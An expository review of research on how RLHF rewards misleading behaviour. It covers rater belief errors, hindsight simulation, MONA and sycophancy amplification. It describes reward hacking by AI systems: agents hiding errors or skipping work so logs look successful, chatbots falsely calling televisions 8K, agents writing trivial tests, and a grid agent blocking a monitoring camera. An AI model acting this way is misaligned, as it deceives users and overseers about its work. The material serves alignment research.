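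When each answer is either right or wrong and the rater either accepts or rejects it, $\bar{E}^{+}$ is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, and $\bar{E}^{-}$ is the share that are right but rejected. If training raises the approval rate without making answers more accurate, at least one of these shares must have changed. Lang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Wen and others in which RLHF made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. But those raters were short of time and had the answers in front of them, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about facts that raters can't see at all.

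### Why the right amount of trust may not exist

A second example from the paper shows that too much suspicion can also do harm. The agent has installed the programming language Python and can now install NumPy, a mathematics library. By default, the log records only errors, so it looks the same whether the installation succeeded or was never attempted. The agent can also turn on verbose logging, which records success but adds text that the rater would rather not read.

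Skipping NumPy is worth 1, a quiet success 6, a verbose success 5 and a failure 0. The chance of success is again 50%. The rater's trust is the probability they assign to a quiet success when they see a silent log.

| What the agent does | True return | Apparent return at 10% trust | Apparent return at 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs NumPy with default logging | 3.0 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Installs NumPy with verbose logging | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
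| Skips NumPy | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

At 10% trust, training selects verbose logging. This is overjustification, in which the agent accepts a lower true return to prove that it did the work. At 90% trust, training selects skipping, whose return the rater overestimates by 4.5.

No level of rater trust would select default logging, even though it is the best choice. An agent that attempts the installation with default logging leaves a silent log when it succeeds and an error when it fails, while an agent that skips the installation always leaves a silent log. A silent log always looks better to the rater than an error, so skipping the installation always looks better than attempting it with default logging.

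This is true even if the rater's belief is accurate when they give the rating. Suppose the current agent always attempts the installation. A silent log then always means success, and a rater who knows this values it at 6. Skipping the installation also produces a silent log, so it looks worth 6 to the rater, while default logging looks worth 3. Training on these ratings therefore teaches the agent to skip. Once it does, a silent log no longer means success, and the rater's belief is wrong every time.

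The CUDA example has the same problem if the installation succeeds only 10% of the time. The agent should then stop after installing the driver, for a return of 1. But if the rater's suspicion is 90%, the rater values stopping at −4.4, because it might be a hidden failure. The rater values openly attempting the installation at −2.5, its true value, so training selects that even though the attempt will probably fail. If suspicion is below 83%, training selects the policy that suppresses errors instead. Lang and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF can't find the best policy in this example when the chance of success is below a third, whatever the rater suspects.

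Suspicion still did less harm than trust in all of these cases. With NumPy, a suspicious rater loses 0.5 compared with the best policy, and a trusting rater loses 2. With CUDA, the suspicious rater loses 0 and the trusting rater 0.5 when installation succeeds half the time, and they lose 3.5 and 4.4 when it succeeds a tenth of the time. The returns are invented, so these results don't establish a general rule, but they give some support for instructing raters not to credit work they can't see.

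Lang and colleagues also show that $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$ if the rater knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly about what it would do. But the rater would also have to know the policy that training is about to produce, and can't learn it from samples of the agent's current behaviour.

This analysis assumes a single rater with fixed values who averages correctly over every possible explanation. Lang and colleagues call this optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. Their experiments use a simulated rater built to match the theoretical model. When they varied the rater's beliefs and the penalties, the agent switched between policies exactly where the theory predicts in the CUDA example and, with four exceptions, in the NumPy example. These experiments check the derivation but don't test what real raters assume when a log shows nothing.

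### Recovering the reward from known beliefs

Ordinary RLHF goes wrong partly because it interprets the ratings incorrectly. If developers knew the rater's beliefs, $B$, they could look for a reward function that explains the rater's choices when averaged over those beliefs.

In the NumPy example with 10% trust, the comparisons reveal that the silent log looks worth 1.5 to the rater. Other logs leave no doubt about what happened, and they show that installing Python is worth 1. The value $g$ of a quiet success must therefore satisfy

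$$0.1\,g + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.5$$

so $g = 6$, which is correct. With that value, the developer can work out that default logging is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3 on average and train the agent to use it. The rater's choices contained the necessary information all along, although ordinary RLHF would have used them to train verbose logging.

The calculation depends on knowing the rater's trust quite precisely. If the developer thinks it is 20%, the same equation gives $g = 3.5$, and verbose logging wrongly appears to be better, as it does for any estimate above 12.5%. Lang and colleagues prove that small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided that exact beliefs would determine the returns completely. The errors may have to be very small, however, since an error of three percentage points here would change which policy the developer trains.

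Even perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs can leave the reward uncertain. Let $\mathbf{B}$ be the table of all the beliefs $B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})$, and let $\Gamma$ be the operation that adds up state rewards into returns. Two return functions, $G$ and $G + G'$, lead to identical choices if

$$G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \,\cap\, \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

The first condition means that $G'$ averages to zero under the rater's belief for every possible observation. The second means that some set of state rewards adds up to $G'$. Lang and colleagues call the set of functions that meet both conditions the ambiguity. If only the zero function meets them, the rater's choices determine the true return up to a constant, and that constant doesn't affect which policy is best.

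Unlike the NumPy example, the CUDA example is ambiguous, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the rater considers the two cases equally likely, we can infer from their choices only that the average value is 11. The true values are 11 and 11, but the choices would fit equally well with 1 for a success with normal logging and 21 for a success with errors suppressed. With the second pair, suppressing errors would be worth 8 on average and normal logging −1.5, so training would again teach the agent to suppress errors. A person would dismiss that pair as absurd, but the comparisons can't rule it out, no matter how many are collected.

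Lang and colleagues tested the method in four settings where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy, giving the algorithm the simulated rater's exact beliefs. It found the best policy in three. It failed in the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success, where ambiguity about the reward function remained. Ambiguity also remained in one of the three successes, and they attribute that success to luck. In another case they describe, some reward functions that fit the rater's choices would train a worse policy than ordinary RLHF does. Correcting for the rater's beliefs is therefore not always safer than ignoring them, and a developer would need some other reason to choose among the reward functions that fit.

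### Modelling beliefs without the rater's exact concepts

For a real coding agent, nobody could write down $\mathbf{B}$, because it would need a probability for every possible history of the computer given every possible log. People don't hold beliefs in that form. A rater is more likely to wonder whether the tests passed or whether the agent deleted anything important.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore model a rater who thinks in terms of such features. (Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than the people judging them.) In simplified notation, let $h$ be everything that happened and $o$ what the rater saw. The list $\phi(h)$ records how strongly each feature was really present, $b(o)$ records how strongly the rater believes it was present, and $w$ contains the value that the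 rater places on each feature. Then

$$G(h) = w \cdot \phi(h), \qquad \bar{G}(o) = w \cdot b(o)$$

The rater's choices depend on the second quantity, but the developer wants the first. If the developer knows $\phi$ and $b$, they can find the weights that explain the choices and apply them to what really happened.

Ambiguity remains if some change to the weights would alter the value of a real history without changing how good any observation looks to raters. For instance, if it never occurs to raters that an agent might delete backups, the feature for deleted backups is zero in all their beliefs, so their choices can't reveal how much they would mind. The ambiguity disappears only if raters' beliefs vary enough across the observations they see for their choices to reveal the value of every feature that matters in the real histories.

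Developers are unlikely to know a rater's exact features, so Lang and Forré relax this requirement. Suppose the developer has a larger set of features, with real strengths $\hat{\phi}(h)$ and believed strengths $\hat{b}(o)$. This larger model covers the rater's model if a single matrix $M$ translates both lists:

$$\phi(h) = M\hat{\phi}(h), \qquad b(o) = M\hat{b}(o)$$

The developer doesn't need to know $M$. Substituting these equations into the earlier ones gives $G(h) = (M^{\top}w)\cdot\hat{\phi}(h)$ and $\bar{G}(o) = (M^{\top}w)\cdot\hat{b}(o)$, so the same weights on the larger features give both the true and the apparent value. The main result is that if the larger model covers the rater's and has no ambiguity of its own, any weights that reproduce the apparent value of the observations also give the true value of each full history.

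For example, a rater might care about how much of a job the agent finished, while the developer's features record each step separately. Adding up the steps gives the amount finished, and adding up the rater's beliefs about each step gives the amount the rater expects was finished. But if the rater cares only about whether every step succeeded, addition isn't enough. A rater who gives each of two steps a 50% chance of success could believe there is anywhere from a 0 to 50% chance that both succeeded, depending on whether they expect the steps to fail together. The developer would have to include "both steps succeeded" as a separate feature.

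A larger set of features is more likely to cover the rater's, but the developer must also infer more weights from the raters' choices. The more features the developer's model includes, the more varied the raters' beliefs have to be to eliminate the ambiguity.

Lang and Forré propose getting the larger set from a foundation model, which is a network trained on broad data, like the ones behind chat assistants. The network's internal activity might represent many of the concepts that people use. A developer would use the rater's choices to fit a linear reward on the network's representation of what the rater saw, then apply the same weights to its representation of the full record. The developer would not have to list the rater's concepts or write down their beliefs by hand.

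The paper contains no experiments, so it leaves open whether any existing model meets these conditions. A model might represent the right concepts for the full record but combine them differently when it has only the log. It would also have to represent the rater's belief, including any mistakes, rather than its own better guess. Suppose a model knows from experience that a silent log means a successful NumPy installation 20% of the time, while the rater believes 10%. A developer who used the model's figure would value a quiet success at 3.5 instead of 6 and train the agent to use verbose logging. A more knowledgeable model could therefore be a worse guide to the rater's values unless it can also represent what the rater doesn't know.

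## Predictions of how an answer will turn out

Raters who can see everything an agent has done may still not know how well it will turn out. A rater who scores an answer about a job offer on the day it is written has to predict what the user will decide and how the job will go, and bases that prediction partly on the answer. An answer that makes the job sound better than it is can therefore earn a higher rating, even if the user later regrets taking the job.

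In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a method in which raters judge advice only after seeing its actual or simulated outcome.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

The true utility of advice is the return, or discounted sum of rewards, that the user's actions earn after the conversation, with each reward measured by the user's own preferences. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind when the conversation ends, including what they now believe and intend. $EU(s,z)$ is then the average utility for a user who leaves in state of mind $z$ when the world is really in state $s$. In simplified notation, the two values are

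$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^{W}}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

The foresight value averages over $b$, the person's beliefs about the world after the conversation. The hindsight value averages over $P^{W}$, the probabilities assigned by a world model, a model that predicts the consequences of actions. If the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's prompt, the advice doesn't affect $P^{W}$.

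Advice affects both values by changing what the user does, as it should. Under foresight, it also changes the estimate of what those actions will achieve.

For example, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. Buying a suitable television is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one −1 and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot falsely says that one of them is 8K, and the shopper is 90% sure this is true, the purchase looks worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An honest reply leads the shopper to buy nothing, which is worth 0. The false reply therefore has the higher foresight value, although its true utility is −1.

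### From advice to rating

In hindsight simulation, a real or simulated user gets advice from the chatbot and then makes a decision, such as buying one of the televisions. The world model simulates what happens next, such as the buyer unpacking the television and finding that it isn't 8K. The rater judges the advice only after seeing both the conversation and the outcome. The rest of the training pipeline stays the same.

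Liang and colleagues tested two versions of hindsight. In partial hindsight, the rater gets limited information about the outcome, much as a real buyer learns about the product they bought but not the alternatives. In oracle hindsight, the rater gets full information.

### Why an inaccurate simulator can still help

The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate to remove the reward for lying. Suppose it reports the wrong outcome for 20% of purchases, at random. Buying the unsuitable television then appears to be worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6 on average. That is higher than the true value of −1, but still below the 0 for the honest reply. Random errors like these shrink the difference between good and bad purchases but don't reverse it, as long as the simulator is right more than half the time.

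Liang and colleagues argue that because the simulator's mistakes don't depend on the chatbot's reply, the chatbot has no incentive to distort them. Hiding the reply from the simulator does prevent persuasion, but the reply still influences which product the user buys. The simulator may be wrong about some products more often than others, and a policy can exploit a consistent error. For example, if the simulator assigns a 60% chance of being 8K to a television with no listed resolution, when the real figure is 20%, buying one looks worth 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 but is really worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Training would then favour steering shoppers towards televisions with no listed resolution.

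The experiments suggest that simulated hindsight can help even when the simulator is small. Using a small chatbot's own model as the simulator, instead of a much larger one, lowered true utility after training only from 0.18 to 0.12, on a scale from −1 to 1. Training without hindsight gave −0.71.

### The simulated shopping experiment

Those figures come from an online shop that Liang and colleagues simulated. Each customer had one essential requirement and could choose among three versions of a product, such as a laptop or a refrigerator. The chatbot saw a list of eight features for each version, some marked as unspecified, and the customer had to ask the chatbot about the features. In some scenarios the customer could see the prices, and in others only the chatbot could.

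The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers and the outcomes. It was also the AI judge that compared the service at two shops, providing 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. The researchers then tested the chatbots on another 1,200 scenarios.

They scored true utility from the purchase. Buying nothing counted as 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement counted as −1. Buying a suitable product counted as the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,860 for a suitable 8K television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

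As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. The table shows the final results for Llama-2-7B with DPO and with PPO, an algorithm that uses a reward model. Both measures range from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
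| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

No purchase can score below −1, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their one requirement. Average satisfaction was still equivalent to 4.9 out of 5. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama-3-8B in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice.

For example, one customer wanted the cheapest 8K television. The two 8K models cost $1,438 and $1,860, and a third model cost $1,010 but had no listed resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that the third was 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended the $1,438 model.

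*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same team, measured how often training produced such claims. It used the same shopping scenarios but varied the information Llama-3-8B had about whether the cheapest product had the required feature. The table shows how often the model generated a claim that the product had the feature.

| What the chatbot knew | Before training | After training on immediate ratings |
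|---|---|---|
| The feature was present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The feature was not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The feature was absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate what the model treated as true. They concluded that training had mostly not made the model wrong about the facts but had weakened the link between those facts and its statements to customers. True but misleading statements also became more harmful. Such a statement was associated with a drop of 0.49 in the customer's utility before training and 0.89 afterwards.

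Partial hindsight can miss a false answer when the customer still gets what they needed. In another scenario, two dishwashers had the adjustable racks that a customer needed, one for $950 and one for $770, and the customer couldn't see the prices. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model was suitable. The customer bought it and got the right racks, so the outcome didn't show that a cheaper suitable model existed.

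### Two hundred human shoppers

The simulated customers might not behave like people, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people through Prolific, an online research platform. Each person received a shopping requirement and could ask a chatbot about the required feature and the price. Half got replies from a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate ratings, and half from a version trained with partial hindsight. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers counted a return as regret.

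| Measure | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The ratings before the outcome were practically identical for the two chatbots, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to choose one over the other. The differences in the other three rows are far too large to be chance variation between participants. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate ratings. People can evidently give informative immediate ratings if the chatbot has given them accurate information.

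The evidence is narrow despite the number of participants. Participants saw only ten scenarios with pre-generated replies, so each chatbot contributed just ten samples of its advice. They couldn't question the chatbot about a doubtful claim or check the claim elsewhere. The session took about five minutes and involved no real purchase. Models of 7 or 8 billion parameters are also far smaller than those behind leading chat assistants, and a larger model might lie less readily or more convincingly.

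An AI judge made all the comparisons used to train both chatbots, so the training included no human ratings. To check the judge, Liang and colleagues had 30 people compare two shops in each of ten further scenarios. The judge agreed with the majority in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to estimate the rate of agreement with the majority precisely. A judge that agreed with the majority only three-quarters of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching all ten.

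The outcomes were also unusually easy to simulate, because whether a television has 8K resolution is settled before the customer buys it. The chatbot was therefore exploiting present facts hidden from raters as much as uncertainty about the future, and showing raters the product list might have worked as well as simulating an outcome. A list like that would not help raters predict whether someone will like a new job.

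### Outcomes that take months

Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings approach ideal ratings as the rater sees further ahead. If the reward at each step lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, whatever happens after the first $N$ steps can change the difference between two policies' utilities by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

For slow outcomes, this limit shrinks slowly. If each step is a day and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, up to 73% of the largest possible difference could still lie ahead after a month of follow-up, and up to 2.5% after a year. The proof also covers only how far ahead the rater sees and leaves out how accurate the simulation is. Simulations of someone's career will probably become less accurate the further they run.

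The alternative is to wait and ask real users. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose longitudinal feedback, in which users who opt in answer questions days or weeks after a conversation. They want developers to use the answers first to evaluate models, then to train them once researchers have validated the answers. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable reply on any one evening, but over several weeks such replies can keep the user from facing the situation. This effect would not show up in a rating of any single reply.

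Late feedback is hard to train on because, when a user reports a regret in March, it is unclear which of February's forty replies caused it. Anderson and colleagues describe three ways around this problem. The least resource-intensive is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty. The most resource-intensive is to compare whole series of conversations by how they ended. A value model, which predicts the outcome of an unfinished conversation, falls between these.

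A value model can give a reward after each reply equal to the change in the predicted outcome. Suppose it predicts 3 out of 5 at the start and 5 after a flattering reply, but the real outcome is 2. The flattering reply earns +2, and the final correction subtracts 3. The total is −1, which is the real outcome minus the first prediction, so raising the prediction with flattery doesn't increase the total reward. This protection depends on eventually observing the real outcome. If a developer trains on the predictions alone, the value model becomes another forecaster that sees the answer before scoring it, and the policy can learn to inflate its predictions.

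A small trial has tested collecting late ratings, but not training on them. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompted people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ended and again when they opened an email that seemed related, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Over two weeks, eight people had 182 eligible conversations and rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart.

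Trust was the only one of five measures to change significantly (*p* = 0.045). Participants changed 40 of their trust ratings, lowering 32 of them. With five measures and eight people, this is weak evidence of a general decline. The interviews are more informative about why people changed their minds. One participant had relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy when emailing colleagues about it, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer applied.

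About 69% of the conversations concerned homework, and two weeks is too short to see how a career or financial decision turns out. A related email also doesn't prove that the person followed the advice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues add that some changes in ratings may reflect hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. Late ratings are therefore not necessarily more accurate than early ones.

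Even an honest hindsight rating depends partly on luck. Suppose good advice works out 80% of the time and poor advice 60%. If a rater sees one outcome of each, the good advice does better in 32% of cases and worse in 12%, and the rest are ties. The rater will wrongly prefer the poor advice in about a quarter of the cases that aren't tied. This error is random, so it averages out with more data, unlike the bias caused by persuasive answers. A simulator can also average it out by replaying the same decision many times, which a real user can't do.

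Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups can be sparse, biased and intrusive. They reply that developers already optimise for measures such as engagement and retention, which also affect users' lives in the long run but receive no comparable scrutiny.

### The case for rewarding foresight

Judging an agent by its results can reward plans that nobody would have approved in advance. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that the reward should include raters' predictions but not later outcomes. The method they developed at Google DeepMind, Myopic Optimisation with Non-myopic Approval, targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high total reward through several steps that together do something the developer doesn't want.

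In state $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action $a_i$ that maximises the reward now plus the expected rewards from every later step:

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

MONA drops the sum and adds an approval reward:

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i) + r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward, and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The optimisation is myopic because it ignores what actually happens after the current step. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer thinks each step will help. Trainers in the dog-training experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues had already given somewhat similar feedback, rewarding steps that seemed likely to lead to a better route.

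An agent might first write tests for a program and then write the program, earning one reward for valid tests and another for passing them. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9 for validity, but the agent's program will pass 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, giving 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 for thorough tests and 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9 for trivial ones, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. MONA leaves out the later reward when training the test-writing step. Both kinds of test then earn 0.9, and the agent gains nothing by making its later work easier to pass. If the overseer values thoroughness even slightly, the agent learns to write thorough tests.

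Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A MONA agent has an incentive to influence the current state and reward, but not later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to make the overseer think an action will turn out well. A chatbot that wrongly describes a television as 8K does this in a single reply, so MONA would reward the lie just as ordinary RLHF does. Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't fix sycophancy or other single-step reward hacking.

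### Experiments with MONA

The researchers ran the test-writing task with Gemini 1.5 Flash on Python problems, training it ten times with each method. They prompted it to start as a bad programmer so that training could improve it. Ordinary training produced simple tests and programs that passed them but did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA resulted in a lower measured reward but better programs, even though both methods used the same rewards at each step.

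In a second task, the agent summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then made a decision from the summary. Nationality still affected the decisions under ordinary training, even though the summaries never mentioned it, but not under MONA.

The third task was a small grid in which an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with one box so that it could push in two. MONA taught it to push in one box and stop. The approval reward in this task came from a policy that already behaved as intended, and the researchers could add errors to it. With larger errors, the agent had to plan several steps ahead to do well, but at some planning horizon it still succeeded without blocking the camera.

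These tasks are deliberately simple, and two of them have only two steps. They show that ordinary training can produce multi-step hacks and that removing later rewards can prevent them, but not how often such hacks would arise in ordinary use.

### When approval depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on results. In the loan task, they passed each summary to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and used the reward from its decision as the approval. The hack returned because the agent learned to write summaries that nudged the fixed copy towards the decisions with the highest reward. They see this as a concrete way hindsight feedback can fail. They expect foresight, combined with other methods to catch single-step hacks, to be safer for future systems with superhuman abilities.

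The simulated customer in hindsight training resembles the fixed decision-maker, since the chatbot's words influence its choice and the result of that choice determines the rating. A chatbot could learn wording that steers customers towards whatever the simulator overrates. The shopping experiment showed no sign of this, and true utility rose. But its outcomes were simple facts about products, which left little for a chatbot to exploit.

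Farquhar and colleagues say approval is safest when overseers ask how they would finish the task themselves and whether the agent's step would help. This is very restrictive, so they expect overseers will often do better to predict how useful the step will be to the agent. A prediction market or a research team could make better forecasts, but they might foresee a high reward without noticing that it comes from a hack. Basing approval on simulated outcomes gives up more of the protection against such hacks, and basing it on real outcomes turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

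The dispute arises partly because the two methods address different failures. Hindsight helps when a single answer misleads someone about a result that a simulator can predict reasonably well, while foresight helps when an agent takes many steps and could find a way to get high reward that no overseer understands. An agent that manages someone's savings could both oversell a fund in one message and arrange a year of trades so that its reports don't show the risk. Neither paper tests the two methods together.

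### The price of foresight

An agent that learns only plans its overseer can appreciate will miss good plans that the overseer can't. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer scoring moves by foresight would probably have given it a low score, and MONA would have trained the program not to play it. In Go this would have no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward is imperfect, a move that baffles the overseer might equally be exploiting a flaw in the reward.

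For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose failures developers could usually detect and correct. They proposed it for systems whose plans people can no longer check, and for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

The loss in performance could be much larger when the overseer predicts outcomes poorly. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the near-perfect approval in the grid task with approval from a model that had learned from examples to predict good and bad behaviour. In the original data, ordinary training led to the camera hack 91.5% of the time, while MONA led to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. With the best version of the learned approval, the agent never hacked but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

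The agent's failure to hack is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained it for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might have taught the agent to do the task properly or brought the hack back.

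## How training amplifies a small rating bias

A shift in the ratings, whichever expectation causes it, reaches users only through the reward model and the training that follows. Shapira and colleagues traced this path for sycophancy and found the condition that determines whether training makes a model agree with false beliefs more often. Their finding shows how a modest preference among raters can become near-constant behavior in the trained model.

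### When training increases agreement

The analysis covers prompts in which the user states or implies something false, for example that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. Each possible response either agrees with the user ($A = 1$) or corrects them ($A = 0$). The policy's sycophancy is the average share of its responses that agree.

The ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by a weight, $e^{\beta r}$, so the change in agreement on a prompt is

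$$P_{\pi^{*}}(A=1) - P_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(A,\; e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}$$

Training increases agreement exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that among the responses the starting policy would give, the agreeing ones tend to have larger weights. The denominator, the average weight, affects the size of the change but not its direction.

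Let $p$ be the share of the starting policy's responses that agree, $m_1$ the average weight of the agreeing responses and $m_0$ the average weight of the correcting ones. The same change is then

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, so comparing average weights amounts to comparing average rewards. Weak optimisation thus increases agreement if agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap.

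### From 62% of votes to 89% of answers

Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 62% of the time, as in the earlier example of a misconception that four in five people hold. The Bradley–Terry model converts this rate to a reward gap of about 0.5. Suppose also that the starting policy agrees 40% of the time, so the odds of agreement are 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. Training multiplies these odds by $e^{0.5\beta}$. At $\beta = 2$ they become 1.8, and the policy agrees 64% of the time. At $\beta = 5$ they become 8.1, and it agrees 89% of the time.

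The raters still prefer the correction in 38% of comparisons, but at $\beta = 5$ the policy gives a correction only 11% of the time. At $\beta = 10$, the low end of the range Slocum and colleagues describe as typical, it does so 1% of the time.

Training also exaggerates a preference against agreement. If raters chose the agreeing answer 38% of the time, agreement would fall from 40% to 20% at $\beta = 2$ and to 5% at $\beta = 5$.

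The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the starting policy nearly always gives the same kind of answer. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge hardly changes, which is true only if the optimisation is fairly weak. With the same gap of 0.5, a model that initially agrees 1% of the time would agree 11% of the time at $\beta = 5$ and 60% at $\beta = 10$.

### Where the reward gap comes from

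A comparison between two agreeing answers can show which of them is clearer or kinder, but not whether raters like agreement. The same is true of two correcting answers. Only a mixed pair, with one answer of each kind, can show whether raters favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues summarise the votes on mixed pairs by their average log-odds:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

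Here $y_1$ is an agreeing answer and $y_0$ is a correcting one. If the Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the raters' vote shares exactly, the mean reward gap equals $B$.

A preference dataset may contain fewer informative pairs than its size suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded three datasets and found that the two responses were equally agreeable in 40% of pairs from HH-RLHF, 52% from Chatbot Arena and 70% from Community Alignment.

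Real votes may also not fit Bradley–Terry, for example if raters prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which $B$ is positive but the fitted reward favours correction. They also prove a limit on how far the reward gap between agreement and correction can differ from $B$. Suppose every vote share on mixed pairs, real or predicted, lies between 20% and 80%, and the predictions are wrong by two percentage points on average. The gap can then fall short of $B$ by at most 0.02 / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.125, so a $B$ of 0.5 still guarantees a gap in favour of agreement.

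Balancing a dataset between two sides of an issue doesn't remove this bias, because $B$ can be positive both for users who support a policy and for users who oppose it.

The theory also treats each prompt separately, but a real reward model generalizes across prompts. If raters like warm wording, and if agreeing answers tend to be warmer, agreement can gain reward even on prompts where no rater compared a mixed pair.

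### Why a majority is not always enough

Even if raters choose the agreeing answer over a non-agreeing one 99% of the time, agreeing answers can have a lower mean reward. Shapira and colleagues prove this by adding a few agreeing answers that raters almost never choose. Log-odds have no lower limit, so a few very large losses can lower the mean more than many small wins raise it.

The table compares three invented cases, each with a starting policy that agrees 40% of the time. In the first, every agreeing answer has a reward 0.5 above every correction. In the second, a tenth of the agreeing answers endorse something dangerous and win only 1% of comparisons, while the rest win 60%. In the third, agreeing answers have a reward of 0.5 and most corrections have a reward of 0, but one correction in twenty is excellent and has a reward of 2.

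| Case | Votes for agreement | Mean reward gap | Agreement at β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gap everywhere | 62% | +0.5 | 52% | 64% | 89% |
| Some dangerous agreeing answers | 54% | −0.09 | 47% | 57% | 82% |
| Some excellent corrections | 60% | +0.4 | 45% | 33% | 1% |

When the dangerous answers are included, the mean gap is negative, so very weak training reduces agreement. But the reduction is tiny and ends when $\beta$ reaches about 0.1. Beyond that, training has mostly eliminated the dangerous answers, and the mild preference for the other agreeing answers increases agreement.

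With the excellent corrections, the mean gap is positive and agreement rises at first, but agreement almost disappears under stronger training because the weight $e^{\beta r}$ grows fastest for the answers with the highest reward. The mean gap therefore predicts the effect of training reliably only when optimisation is weak. Under strong optimisation, the best few answers of each kind matter most, provided that training samples them.

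### Best-of-N selection

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy produces $N$ responses to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest reward. A larger $N$ means stronger optimisation. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in agreement is

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(A,\; U^{N-1}\big)$$

where $U$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than this one.

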